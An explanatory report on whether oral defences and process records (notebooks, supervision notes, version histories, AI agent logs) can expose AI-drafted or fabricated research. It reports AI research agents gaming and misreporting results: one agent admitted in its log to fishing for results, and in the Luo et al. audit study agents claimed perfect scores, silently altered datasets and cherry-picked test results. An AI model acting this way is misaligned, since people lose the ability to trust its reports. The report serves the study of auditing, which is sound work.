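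These figures largely predate AI drafting, and they do not show that examiners are lenient, because many weak candidates leave before the viva. For each candidate who fails a viva, several others never reach one. *A study of the PhD examination* (Houston, 2018) cites an official estimate that only 71% to 82% of full-time research students in England would eventually complete.

The written thesis seems to settle most results before the viva. Houston observed ten vivas at six institutions between 2011 and 2014 and interviewed 43 people involved in examining, including supervisors and candidates. Examiners formed a judgement from the thesis and refined it in the viva, and the viva mattered more if the thesis was borderline. Houston thought all ten candidates obviously deserved the degree, so the study can't show what examiners do when a candidate doesn't understand the thesis.

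In some countries the oral defence comes even later in the process. Thomson (2011), in *a convert to the european phd defence*, describes examining at a public defence where the candidate had already revised the thesis in response to the examiners' written reports. Rowe (2026) argues that the viva cannot rescue a system that relies on the thesis as evidence, because it rarely reverses results.

The University of South Australia made an oral compulsory in 2016, and its records allow a rough comparison with examination on the thesis alone. Student Voice AI's *Viva results and candidate experience need separate scrutiny* (2026) summarises research by Alistair McCulloch, Cassandra Loeser and Rachel Bageas on 357 candidates examined there between 2019 and 2023. They compared the examiners' preliminary recommendations with the results after the oral:

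| Result after the oral | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the preliminary recommendation | 232 | 65% |
| Higher | 120 | 34% |
| Lower | 5 | 1.4% |

Without an oral, the result would presumably have been close to the preliminary recommendation. By that comparison, the oral changed a third of the results, nearly always in the candidate's favour. But examiners may have written cautious reports because they knew they could raise the result later, and other steps between the preliminary and final recommendations may also have affected the outcome. A lower result is also not necessarily a fail.

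Nearly all of these candidates must have written most of their theses before ChatGPT was released. If King's is right and AI drafting is now common, more results should fall after the oral. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for candidates who submitted in 2025 or 2026, though any university with a similar procedure could produce them from its files.

The viva also does not test what candidates write after it. In the DiscoverPhDs figures, about 95% of successful candidates then revised their theses. According to the University of Leeds' *Understand viva outcomes*, examiners there cannot fail a resubmitted thesis without holding a second viva, but they may pass it without one. This protects candidates from unfair failure, but a candidate could have AI rewrite a weak thesis and pass without answering questions about the new version.

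### How far examiners agree

Poole's *Examining the doctoral viva* asked staff in education departments at 16 English universities about the viva and found contrasting views of its purpose, value and reliability. The UK has no common standard for vivas, as Louise Morley, a professor of education, points out in Times Higher Education's *Are PhD vivas still fit for purpose?* In 2002, Mullins and Kiley remarked that there had also been surprisingly little work on how examiners judge the written thesis.

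Nobody appears to have had two panels separately examine the same doctoral candidate, which would measure agreement between panels directly. The closest figure comes from an introductory computing course of 628 students, where staff gave each student two five-minute orals. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between the two scores, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of students were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

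A two-hour viva contains 24 times as much questioning as a five-minute oral. The standard formula for lengthening a test gives a correlation of about 0.93 between two such vivas. This is too high, because the formula assumes that each five minutes provides independent evidence. An examiner who dislikes the candidate's method, for example, will be influenced by that throughout the two hours.

### Trials with students

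No study appears to have tested whether doctoral examiners can tell candidates who wrote their theses from candidates who had AI write them. The examiners interviewed for *Preserving doctoral integrity* regarded the viva as a form of quality assurance, especially given generative AI, but their opinion doesn't show how well it works. A test would be feasible because many departments already hold mock defences. Volunteers could each defend one chapter they had written and one that AI had drafted from their data, and examiners could try to identify which was which.

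The recent evidence comes from taught courses. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a course on managing AI products at New York University. Students submitted thoughtful written analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. The teachers then replaced the final examination with an oral one, in which an AI system questioned 73 students over two semesters about their own projects and a case study.

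This partly supports King's, since students can submit work that looks good but that they cannot discuss. But Ipeirotis and Rizakos call their article a field report, not a controlled study. They did not know which students had used AI, or how many would have struggled to explain their work before chatbots. Their system was also not set up to test their claim that students cannot improvise consistent answers about work they did not do.

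Sarne and colleagues examined 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in 2026. Students could use AI to write their programs. An AI examiner then read each program and asked three questions about specific lines, making them harder or easier depending on the student's answers. Students typed their replies in a 16-minute examination. A second AI agent scored the program without seeing the examination, and a third scored the examination without direct access to the program.

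On the last exercise, the oral scores were unrelated to the quality of the programs (correlation −0.07) but moderately related to the students' average grades across the degree (0.42). The course also marked two exercises with automatic tests, but the median test score was 100, so the tests hardly distinguished between students. If students' wider grades partly reflect understanding, the oral questions measured something that the submitted work did not. No human examiner scored the same students, so it isn't clear what the oral scores measured.

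The system also judged whether each student seemed to have written the program, mainly by whether the student spoke about it as an author would. It recorded authorship as established in 438 of 461 examinations. In one of these, another agent had found strong signs of machine-generated code, but the student explained the program step by step and scored 92. Another student could not explain a line that stopped a loop in their program and said they had not written it. The system recorded authorship as not established and gave the student 69.

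Sarne and colleagues never checked the authorship ratings against what students had done, so the 438 does not measure accuracy. The student who scored 92 may have written the program in a tidy style, or may have had AI write it and then learned how it worked. The course allowed both, and the grade did not depend on which the student had done. In a doctoral viva, where examiners may have to decide who did the work, the same fluent explanation would not be enough to tell them.

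### Confirmatory and exploratory questions

Storey wants examiners to replace confirmatory questions, which a candidate can answer by repeating the thesis, with exploratory ones, which make the candidate reason about something the thesis does not settle. This would require training, which universities often don't give supervisors and examiners, or limit to a single workshop. If examiners have doubts about integrity, Storey would have them delay the decision and investigate, and deny the degree if necessary. Storey would also have supervisors question candidates throughout the doctorate to give them practice before the final defence.

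Storey's case that the present defence is mostly ceremonial relies partly on Nir and Bogler (2021). *International examiners’ participation of the Viva* found that examiners from abroad could rarely bring about significant changes in a student's research. This is weak evidence about whether vivas detect candidates who do not understand their theses, because a viva might expose such a candidate while changing very little in the thesis.

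Storey gives no sample questions, but the difference is easy to show with Ruiz's thesis on coated steel. Suppose that it claims: "The coating reduced loss of mass by 40% over twelve weeks." An examiner might ask two confirmatory questions:

- Why did you measure corrosion by loss of mass?
- What are the main limitations of your experiment?

Ruiz could prepare for both in an evening. The methods chapter answers the question about mass, any chatbot can list limitations, and a candidate who had barely read the thesis could memorise a respectable reply. Two exploratory questions would be harder:

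- You left out two plates whose coating had cracked. If you put them back, what happens to the 40%, and what does the claim then mean for somebody who buys the coating?
- Suppose the coating absorbed some water. What would that do to your weights, and would you see it in the fortnightly figures?

To answer the question about cracked plates, Ruiz needs to see that they probably rusted faster than the others. If bare plates lost an average of 10 grams, intact coated plates 6 grams and cracked ones 13 grams, then the 28 intact and two cracked plates together lost an average of about 6.5 grams. The coating would then reduce the loss by 35%, not 40%. She should also see that the original claim describes only coatings that stay intact, whereas a buyer will get some that crack.

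Absorbed water would add weight and hide some of the lost steel, so the coating would seem to protect the steel better than it does. A coating probably takes up most of its water early, so Ruiz might expect the coated plates to gain weight, or lose very little, in the first few weeks. A good candidate might add that drying the plates thoroughly before each weighing would reduce the problem. A candidate who admits to not having thought of the problem and then works it out aloud has probably shown more understanding than one who gives a polished answer.

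Candidates can rehearse some harder questions too. University of Kent's *Can AI help a PhD student prepare for the unknown?* describes the university's chatbot, which plays the examiner in a practice viva. In one example, a researcher had induced muscle soreness in volunteers to study how people stand up from a chair. The chatbot asked why the researcher had not recruited people already in pain, then pressed the researcher on how well induced soreness represents clinical pain.

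No one can memorise answers to every possible exploratory question, so the best preparation is to understand the thesis. Similarly, Sarne and colleagues regard students having AI explain their programs to them before the examination as a way of studying the code. Such rehearsal does no harm if the examiner cares about understanding.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a physics course that uses another method to stop students reading out prepared explanations. Students may use AI if they disclose it. Before the defence, the instructor removes all explanatory comments from each student's code. The student then has to explain two or three parts the instructor picks and say why anyone should believe the results. Students who can't show how they verified their results fail the defence, whatever their total score. Thesis examiners could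 do something similar by showing Ruiz one of her own graphs without its caption.

### Fluency and nerves

An oral exam can measure speaking ability as well as knowledge. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, objects that marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or quick answers. About 1% of adults stammer, and an examiner can easily mistake a long pause for ignorance or reliance on AI. Fawcett raises similar concerns about candidates who are anxious or neurodivergent.

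Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, add that students arrive with very different amounts of practice in academic conversation. England's university regulator has called for more vivas and other assessment that students complete without AI, but some departments have introduced them without teaching students how to speak in them. Examiners who reward confidence may therefore be rewarding a student's schooling. Candidates who work in a second language may have the most reason to use AI on their prose, and those who speak haltingly about an AI-polished thesis could be suspected of fraud despite understanding all of it.

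Hurst recommends removing delivery from the marking criteria unless a course is meant to teach public speaking, and this would take almost no resources. Hurst says extra time alone does not help someone with a silent speech block. Hurst thinks some students could instead record a presentation and answer written questions later without losing the protection against AI. That seems wrong if students answer unsupervised, since they could give the questions to a chatbot. Typed answers in a supervised room would avoid both problems. Bar-Ilan's students typed their answers on locked-down computers, some of them had extra time, and the examiner's instructions protected students who forgot an exact name or term.

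### Closed doors and appeals

British vivas take place in private, which makes unfair questioning hard to prove. In their slide presentation *Student experiences of the closed-door PhD and Doctorate level viva voce*, Stephenson and Jackson note that a candidate can fail solely on the examiners' view and cannot appeal over the examiners' conduct or expertise. They cite a survey in which 87% of institutions across 32 European countries gave candidates a right to appeal the final decision.

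Stephenson and Jackson (2025), in *Suggestions on the future of the UK Viva*, surveyed 326 UK academics who had examined vivas. Of these, 97% wanted some form of improvement to the viva, and 74% wanted universities to select examiners better. Participants read a summary of known problems before answering, and people who dislike the viva may have been more likely to reply, so the 97% is probably too high for examiners in general. About 90% of candidates report neutral or positive experiences. Some examiners defended the private format, and one called it the best method for judging how much of the work is the student's own.

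Holding vivas in private becomes harder to defend if examiners use them to decide whether AI wrote the thesis. An examiner who finds the answers poor can require corrections, and the candidate can see what to fix, but concluding that the candidate did not write the thesis is an accusation, and without a recording nobody else can review the answers behind it. Sarne and colleagues kept full transcripts, which teaching assistants read to decide students' appeals. Only five appeals contested the oral examination, but all five succeeded. Vivas may contain mistakes at a similar rate, and universities would have little chance of finding them.

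### What orals cost

Teachers of large courses object to oral examinations mainly because of scale, according to *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers. The 628-student course needed about 180 staff hours to give each student two five-minute orals. At Cornell, a biomedical engineering professor and his assistants hold a 20-minute defence with each of 70 students after every set of written problems, which takes about 23 hours a round (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They save time by no longer marking the written work.

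AI examiners are much cheaper. Sarne and colleagues spent at most $1.37 per examination on AI models, plus about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time to run the system for the semester. The low cost makes it practical to examine students more than once, which the researchers recommend because students' scores on two AI-run orals had a correlation of only 0.31.

Cost is a weaker objection for doctorates because the university has already paid for years of supervision. A viva takes several hours of two examiners' time, and an external examiner may have to travel. Exploratory questions add little to this, though they require the examiners to prepare.

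### Defences held online

Online and hybrid vivas have become common in recent years, as *Preserving doctoral integrity* notes. They save travel and suit candidates who live abroad or cannot easily leave home. They also let a candidate get help from an AI system during the examination without the examiners seeing it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Live help is a more serious problem than AI drafting because it weakens the defence as a test of understanding. Exploratory questions don't solve it, since current systems can answer questions like the one about absorbed water. Ipeirotis and Rizakos let students take their examination wherever they chose, but required them to record themselves by webcam and microphone to deter such help. A recording may discourage a nervous student, but it shows only what the camera can see. At Bar-Ilan the students sat in a dedicated room,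 and staff found no violations in the video samples they watched.

The simplest remedy is to hold the defence in person. Candidates who cannot travel to their own university could go to another one nearby, where a staff member stays in the room while the examiners join by video. Candidates who cannot leave home would still need an exception, and examiners should then put less weight on fluent answers.

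### What good answers can prove

Good answers to exploratory questions are strong evidence that a candidate understands the work, provided that nobody is helping. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* notes that this holds however the student produced the work. A teacher quoted in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) makes a similar point about a course in which an AI system questioned students on their written reviews, saying that students had to understand the review whether or not AI had helped to write it.

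King's also asks its examiners to satisfy themselves that the thesis is the candidate's own work. Good answers are weak evidence that it is, and poor answers are not conclusive evidence that it isn't. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain them. Suppose that 20 students in a class of 100 have AI write their programs, and 15 of those 20 can't explain them. If a third of the other 80, about 27, can't explain theirs either, then most of the students who can't explain their programs (27 of 42) wrote them themselves. Doctoral candidates should be much better at explaining their own work than beginners are, but nobody has measured by how much.

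Examiners can instead ask how the work came about. The International Center for Academic Integrity recommends asking students about the decisions they made, in short interviews meant to confirm who produced a piece of work. Rowe would ask candidates why they changed their research question, and thinks that nobody who was absent from the process could answer. That seems too confident, because a candidate can prepare a plausible history and the examiners may have nothing to check it against. Such questions can still expose a candidate who had no part in the research. They are much less useful for finding out who wrote the prose, since a candidate who ran the experiment and had AI draft the chapter can describe every decision truthfully.

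Ruiz's defence might go as follows in five different situations:

| What Ruiz did | Does she understand the chapter? | Likely performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the experiment and wrote the chapter | Yes | Good |
| Ran the experiment, had AI draft the chapter and studied it closely | Yes | Good |
| Ran the experiment, had AI draft the chapter and barely read it | No | Poor |
| Invented the weights and wrote the chapter herself | Yes | Good |
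| Ran the experiment and wrote the chapter, but freezes under questioning | Yes | Poor |

Oral defences are worst at exposing invented data. A fabricator who knows corrosion chemistry can explain why the weights look as they do, perhaps better than an honest candidate with puzzling results. Examiners can also fail to question fabricated references, as allegedly happened at the defence of the Hebei thesis.

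Questions may still catch a careless fabricator. If an examiner asks how Ruiz dried the plates before weighing them, and she has never thought about drying, she will probably hesitate or contradict her methods chapter. But if she has read a standard laboratory procedure, she can describe the drying correctly without having touched a plate. To find out whether the weights are real, the examiners would have to see the plates or the laboratory notebook, or ask Petrov, who helped weigh them.

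## Evidence on lab notebooks, supervision records and version histories

Examiners who doubt Ruiz's weights need evidence that dates from the experiment. A process record is evidence that people or machines made during the work, and her project on coated steel could leave several kinds. The table's column on readers is an estimate of ordinary practice, because hardly anyone has measured who opens these records.

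| Record | Who controls it | Who usually reads it | What it mainly helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notebook | Ruiz, and the university if the notebook is electronic | Hale, occasionally | The work happened as reported |
| Raw files from the balance | Whoever runs the laboratory's computers | Ruiz and Petrov | The work happened as reported |
| Supervision notes | Ruiz and Hale | Progress panels, occasionally | Ruiz directed the work and understood it at the time |
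| Version histories of text and code | Ruiz, or the company that hosts the files | Co-authors | Ruiz wrote, or at least assembled, the text and code |
| Log of an AI research agent | Whoever runs the agent | Usually nobody | The analysis ran as reported |

### Notebooks and raw data

A good entry in Ruiz's notebook gives the date, the plate number, the weight, how she dried the plate, and anything odd, such as a cracked coating. She weighed sixty plates at the start and then every fortnight for twelve weeks, for a total of 420 weights. If the balance saves its own file, each weight also has a time. Real weighings would fall on seven days, with a minute or two between plates. Someone who invented the weights in one evening would have no such file.

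According to the Office of Research Integrity's non-binding *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), a reviewer should ideally be able to trace a disputed result to its source data. The Office wants original files with their metadata, such as the creation date, and does not accept screenshots as a substitute. A mismatch between the source file and the published figure may point to falsification. Investigators can also check records beyond the researcher's own files, such as orders to a testing facility shared by many laboratories.

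Outsiders rarely see a notebook unless somebody makes an allegation. NIH requires its own scientists to share the data behind a paper by the time it appears, but it doesn't count laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses, drafts or messages between colleagues as data. Under that policy, a reader of Ruiz's paper would get the 420 weights but not the notebook page that mentions the cracks.

### What a missing notebook implies

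A US researcher who can't produce a notebook has not committed misconduct by that fact alone. Under the current rule in the eCFR, refusing to hand over records is evidence of misconduct, and so is intentionally or knowingly destroying them after learning of an allegation. Under the previous rule, reproduced in Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation*, the absence of records was also evidence if the institution proved the researcher was at fault. Even then, the university association COGR explained, missing documents were not misconduct in themselves.

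Ruiz would therefore be better off if she had never kept a notebook than if she had one and refused to show it. This seems to give researchers little reason to keep records, although a committee can presumably still weigh a missing notebook with the other evidence. Honest researchers who make mistakes have more reason to keep a notebook, because it is the most obvious place to find evidence of honest error.

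Ruiz might also need the notebook for a long time. The federal rule normally covers conduct in the six years before an allegation, but the limit does not apply if the researcher has since reused or cited the disputed part of the work for their own benefit. If Ruiz cites her corrosion figures in every grant application, the period keeps extending.

### The move to electronic notebooks

NIH's in-house scientists have had to document their research electronically since 30 June 2024. NIH (2024) attributed the change to a federal government-wide mandate to convert to electronic records. The agency supplied two commercial products, LabArchives for general use and Signals for chemistry. The requirement does not cover the universities NIH funds. Staff who leave NIH need approval before taking copies of their notebooks. NIH's *Guidelines on the Conduct of Research* (2026) has new guidance on record-keeping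 and electronic records.

Some universities are also replacing paper lab notebooks with electronic ones. New York Medical College (2025) told principal investigators in December 2025 to start moving to its electronic notebook, and stopped allowing paper ones on 30 March 2026.

According to *LabArchives Electronic Lab Notebook*, a guide for researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina, the software keeps every revision, stamps each entry with the date and time, and lets users recover deleted entries. It also lets the head of the laboratory view the notebook.

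A time stamp shows when Ruiz typed an entry, but not when she weighed the plate or whether she did. The stamps would show if she typed up a month of weighings on one Friday, but busy, honest researchers do that too. She can't replace an old entry without leaving a trace, as she could on paper, so a fabricator would have to start inventing weights in the first fortnight and keep to them.

### Supervision notes

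Of the common records, only supervision notes give much evidence of whether the candidate understood the work. A useful note might record that in week six Ruiz reported two cracked plates, Hale asked what she would do with them, and she proposed to weigh them but analyse them separately. That note would give an examiner evidence that Ruiz noticed the problem, understood why it mattered, and made the decision herself before she had a thesis to defend.

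Many notes contain much less. The nearest thing to an audit is Lanzhou's check of signed review pages, which found that most had no comments, but it covered thesis revisions at one university, not regular meetings. Nobody seems to have published a broader survey of supervision records, or tested whether examiners judge theses better when they read those records.

Supervisors also have an interest in the outcome. Hale wants Ruiz to finish, may share authorship of her papers, and would look careless if the notes showed that a problem had gone unnoticed for a year. Still, notes that they write and approve at the time are much better evidence than what either remembers later.

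### Version histories

Word processors and online editors can save earlier versions of a document, and programmers usually keep code in Git, software that records each version with its date and the lines that changed. A chapter written over four months, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, leaves a different history from one added all at once. An earlier draft also cleared the Groningen student in the Dutch case.

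A version history can make honest work look suspicious, for example when a candidate writes in one program and pastes the finished chapter into another. It can also look natural when a candidate has retyped a chatbot's text a page a day. Git takes its dates from the user's own computer by default, and users can rewrite a history before they share it, which programmers often do for harmless reasons such as tidiness.

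The finished text can't show whether someone broke a rule on AI, because a permitted process and a forbidden one can produce the same paragraph. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) therefore estimates the probability of a breach in a peer review given the review, the manuscript, the applicable policy and any available workflow evidence. It also proposes measuring how a detector's accuracy changes as it receives more of that evidence. Ruiz's recast results chapter would need to be assessed the same way, since Auckland might permit it and Royal Holloway would not.

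*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a much stricter history, for a study of provincial calls for funding proposals. The team used Git to seal each stage of the project, including a preplanned test on years of data that its operators had not read. A script inserted every number into the manuscript from its source file. Each number also had a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Every item needed a check by an AI system that had not produced it, and the project logged every refusal, including refusals of its operators' requests.

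This would make it hard to change a result after seeing it, which is a common way for honest researchers to fool themselves. It would not expose false data that somebody sealed at the start. The people who kept the record also described it.

### Logs of AI agents

An AI research agent can log every command it runs, the code it writes, and the output it gets. The agent is often more candid in this log than in the paper. Claude Fable 5, for example, admitted in its log to fishing for better results.

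*Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a log for AI-assisted manuscripts. Each entry lists the section, available inputs, missing information, assumptions, changes to the draft, citations, unresolved risks, and the decisions of the person responsible for the manuscript. Those decisions are the most useful part for accountability. If Ruiz rejected the agent's first statistical model and gave a reason, that is good evidence that she directed the analysis, whereas forty approvals in two minutes would suggest that she did not.

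A log can also contain errors that don't show up when the finished work is checked against it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI peer reviewer that records its evidence in a log and links each criticism to an entry. Two people checked 120 criticisms and the 172 entries behind them. The log supported 98.3% of the criticisms, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the manuscript. Often the system had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

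Developers are starting to build agents whose claims people can trace. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) presents one that stores the source passages behind each idea and narrows its conclusions when an experiment gives weak support. The paper also compares the designs of other systems on such features, but a system designed with them may still make unreliable claims.

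Tang and colleagues report that access to code helped reviewers of the 166 papers from Analemma's automated system find numbers with no traceable source and papers that did not match their own code. These were the most serious faults but not the most common. Reviewers reported flaws in the experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or unfavourable runs left out of the paper, in 22.7% of the reviews, and contradictory numbers in 13.1%. A careful reader can find a contradiction between an abstract and a table without records, but has little chance of finding a missing run.

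### An audit with and without the records

The strongest experiment on process records is the audit that Liu and colleagues cite in their game-model paper. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, a puzzle invented for the experiment, so neither agent could have met it in training and the researchers knew the right answers. The agents had to develop methods for working out a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others.

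In one test, the researchers set a trap by reversing 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the results run by run. The AI Scientist-v2 reported a perfect score in three of the twenty runs. It had sometimes used only part of the dataset or made up its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

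The researchers then collected projects with five kinds of fault:

- the agent chose an unsuitable or conveniently easy dataset for the test;
- test data leaked into training;
- the paper used a misleading measure of success;
- the agent tried many experiments and reported the one that did best on the test data;
- the agent replaced or altered the dataset without saying so.

For each kind of fault, the researchers used equal numbers of faulty and clean projects. The agents chose unsuitable datasets and picked out their best test results without prompting. Leaks and misleading measures occurred too rarely on their own, so the researchers planted them in sound projects. Some of the undisclosed changes of dataset came from the agents' own work, and the researchers planted the rest.

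An AI auditor, told what to look for, judged each project from its paper alone and then with its logs and code as well. Half of the projects were faulty, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. No human auditors took part, although the study's argument is about what journals and conferences should require.

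The 2025 version gives error rates for four of the five faults, based on 100 faulty and 100 clean projects for each. Its auditor was 51.4% accurate overall, compared with 74.0% for the later one.

| Fault | Faulty projects caught, paper alone | Clean projects flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects caught, with records | Clean projects flagged, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable test dataset | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
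| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Records helped most with leaks, where the evidence is a few lines of code. But the researchers had planted those leaks and changed the logs to match, and a planted leak may be easier to spot than a natural one. Whether a dataset is suitable is partly a matter of opinion, which may be why the auditor still flagged 42% of the clean projects even with access to every record. For results picked afterwards, the records doubled the share the auditor caught but did not reduce false alarms.

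### If one paper in twenty is flawed

The 2026 accuracy figures and the auditor's F1 scores (a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms) imply that, from the paper alone, the auditor caught about 34% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged about 26% of clean ones. With records, it caught about 79% and wrongly flagged about 16%. Presumably far fewer than half of the papers that real journals receive are faulty, so the next table applies both sets of rates to 1,000 papers, 50 of them flawed.

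| What the auditor saw | Flawed papers caught | Sound papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version, paper alone | 24 | 421 | 5% |
| 2025 version, with records | 39 | 285 | 12% |
| 2026 version, paper alone | 17 | 248 | 6% |
| 2026 version, with records | 39 | 151 | 21% |

Without records, a flagged paper is hardly more likely to be flawed than any other, and 5% of all the papers are flawed. With records, about one flagged paper in five is flawed. That is far too few to justify rejecting anyone automatically, but checking only the flagged papers could save a lot of labour. If a proper check takes 12 hours, people could examine the 190 flagged papers in 2,280 hours instead of all 1,000 in 12,000, and would still see 39 of the 50 flawed ones.

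This describes a check for one fault at a time. A journal would want to check for all five, and if each check wrongly flagged 16% of sound papers independently of the others, 58% of sound papers would receive at least one flag. Luo and colleagues call the auditor a set of rule-guided prompts, not a general scientific auditor.

A journal could reduce false alarms by asking for records only from papers that already look doubtful. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes software that detects AI-fabricated tables from the paper alone by looking for mismatches between a table's wording and its numbers. It reports high detection with few false alarms on its own test collection. If a screen like this produced a group in which 20% of papers were flawed, about 55% of the 2026 auditor's flags would be correct when it had the records. The software is less reliable on complicated layouts, and its makers say its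 output should not serve as an accusation.

Authors also need a chance to reply. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how organisers of a project to reproduce ICML 2026 papers withdrew a claim that one result was wrong. Their reproduction had compared running times in different units. Other authors in the project confirmed the errors reported in their papers and corrected them.

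### What authors produce when someone asks

The agents in Luo's study logged everything automatically, whereas people do not. There seem to be no good figures on how complete laboratory notebooks are, but editors' requests for raw data give some idea. In 2020 Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor of *Molecular Brain*, reported that he had requested raw data for 41 manuscripts before review. Authors withdrew 21 of them, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data they sent were insufficient. He chose which manuscripts to ask about, so the result is weak evidence about manuscripts in general.

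The anaesthetist John Carlisle reported a larger comparison, of 526 clinical trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, in that journal in 2021. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet of individual patients contained false data, against 2% of the 373 without one. This gap is exaggerated because doubts about a trial were one reason for requesting a spreadsheet. The comparison is still the best evidence that human readers miss problems in papers by human authors when they lack the raw data.

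Data also disappear with time. In 2014 Timothy Vines and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that they had requested the data from 516 papers published 2 to 22 years earlier. Among papers whose authors said what had happened to the data, the odds that the dataset still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age.

### Records written afterwards

People could always write up a notebook after the event, but AI makes a convincing one easier to produce, since a system that can draft a thesis chapter can presumably also draft plausible daily entries. A record that consists only of text kept by the author is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, for much the same reason that the chapter is.

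An author's supporting material can also sway a checker without adding evidence. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* cites a test of an AI assistant that assessed NeurIPS submissions against the conference's checklist. Rewriting the authors' explanations of their checklist answers made its assessments more favourable, though the manuscripts had not changed. Some of the reproducibility audits relied on the authors' training logs instead of rerunning the training.

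Records are much harder to fake when other people hold parts of them. Ruiz could invent a notebook, but could not easily fake the supplier's invoice for sixty plates or the balance file on the university's server, or change what Petrov remembers. Investigators would look for inconsistencies between these sources.

### Who holds the record

US investigators already treat records held by an accused researcher as vulnerable. The eCFR rule requires an institution, whenever possible, to take the records before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation. The institution must keep them secure for seven years after the case ends.

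A record held by the author usually contains more information than one held by an outsider. Ruiz's notebook includes her reasons for leaving out two plates, and the server's balance file does not. But she can lose or alter the notebook, or stop keeping it in a bad week. An outside holder has no reason to alter the record in her favor, but may keep only times and numbers, delete them after a year, or refuse to release them. An AI company's record of Ruiz's chatbot sessions might show whether she or the chatbot drafted her literature review, though she could have used a second account.

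A university that investigates its own professor has a reputation to protect, so it is not a neutral holder of these records either. That is one reason the Office of Research Integrity reviews the evidence from institutions' proceedings.

Ruiz could get much of the benefit of outside custody without handing over her notebook. After each weighing, she could send a hash of that day's file to the university library. The library would learn nothing about her results, but could later confirm that the file had not changed since that date. A fabricator could do this too, but would have to invent the weights one fortnight at a time, before knowing what the later weights should show.

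### The burden on honest researchers

Keeping careful records takes time, mostly that of honest researchers. Ten minutes a day over 220 working days a year comes to 110 hours in a three-year doctorate, or about three weeks of full-time work. Automatic records such as balance files and saved versions take almost no time, but a complete history of drafts exposes every bad idea and late night to anyone who can open it. Candidates may write less freely if they expect an examiner to read their first attempts. Luo and colleagues also mention the storage that full agent logs need and the difficulty of releasing logs from proprietary systems.

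The time spent keeping records is hard to justify if nobody reads them, and Elsevier does not promise that editors will ask for the records it recommends. In the game that Liu and colleagues use to model authors and reviewers, with the invented payoffs from the earlier example, careful audits alone remove the bad outcome only if they cover more than 80% of the papers that would otherwise get a superficial review. These audits only replace a careless review with a careful one. If authors also faced a penalty for failing an audit, far fewer audits would probably be enough.

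Examiners could start by picking two of Ruiz's seven weighing days at random before the viva and asking for the notebook entries and balance files. If she had invented the whole experiment, she would have no genuine files for either day. If she had invented only one day's weights, the examiners would have a 29% chance of picking that day. The request would take them perhaps an hour, and future candidates would know that any day might be checked.
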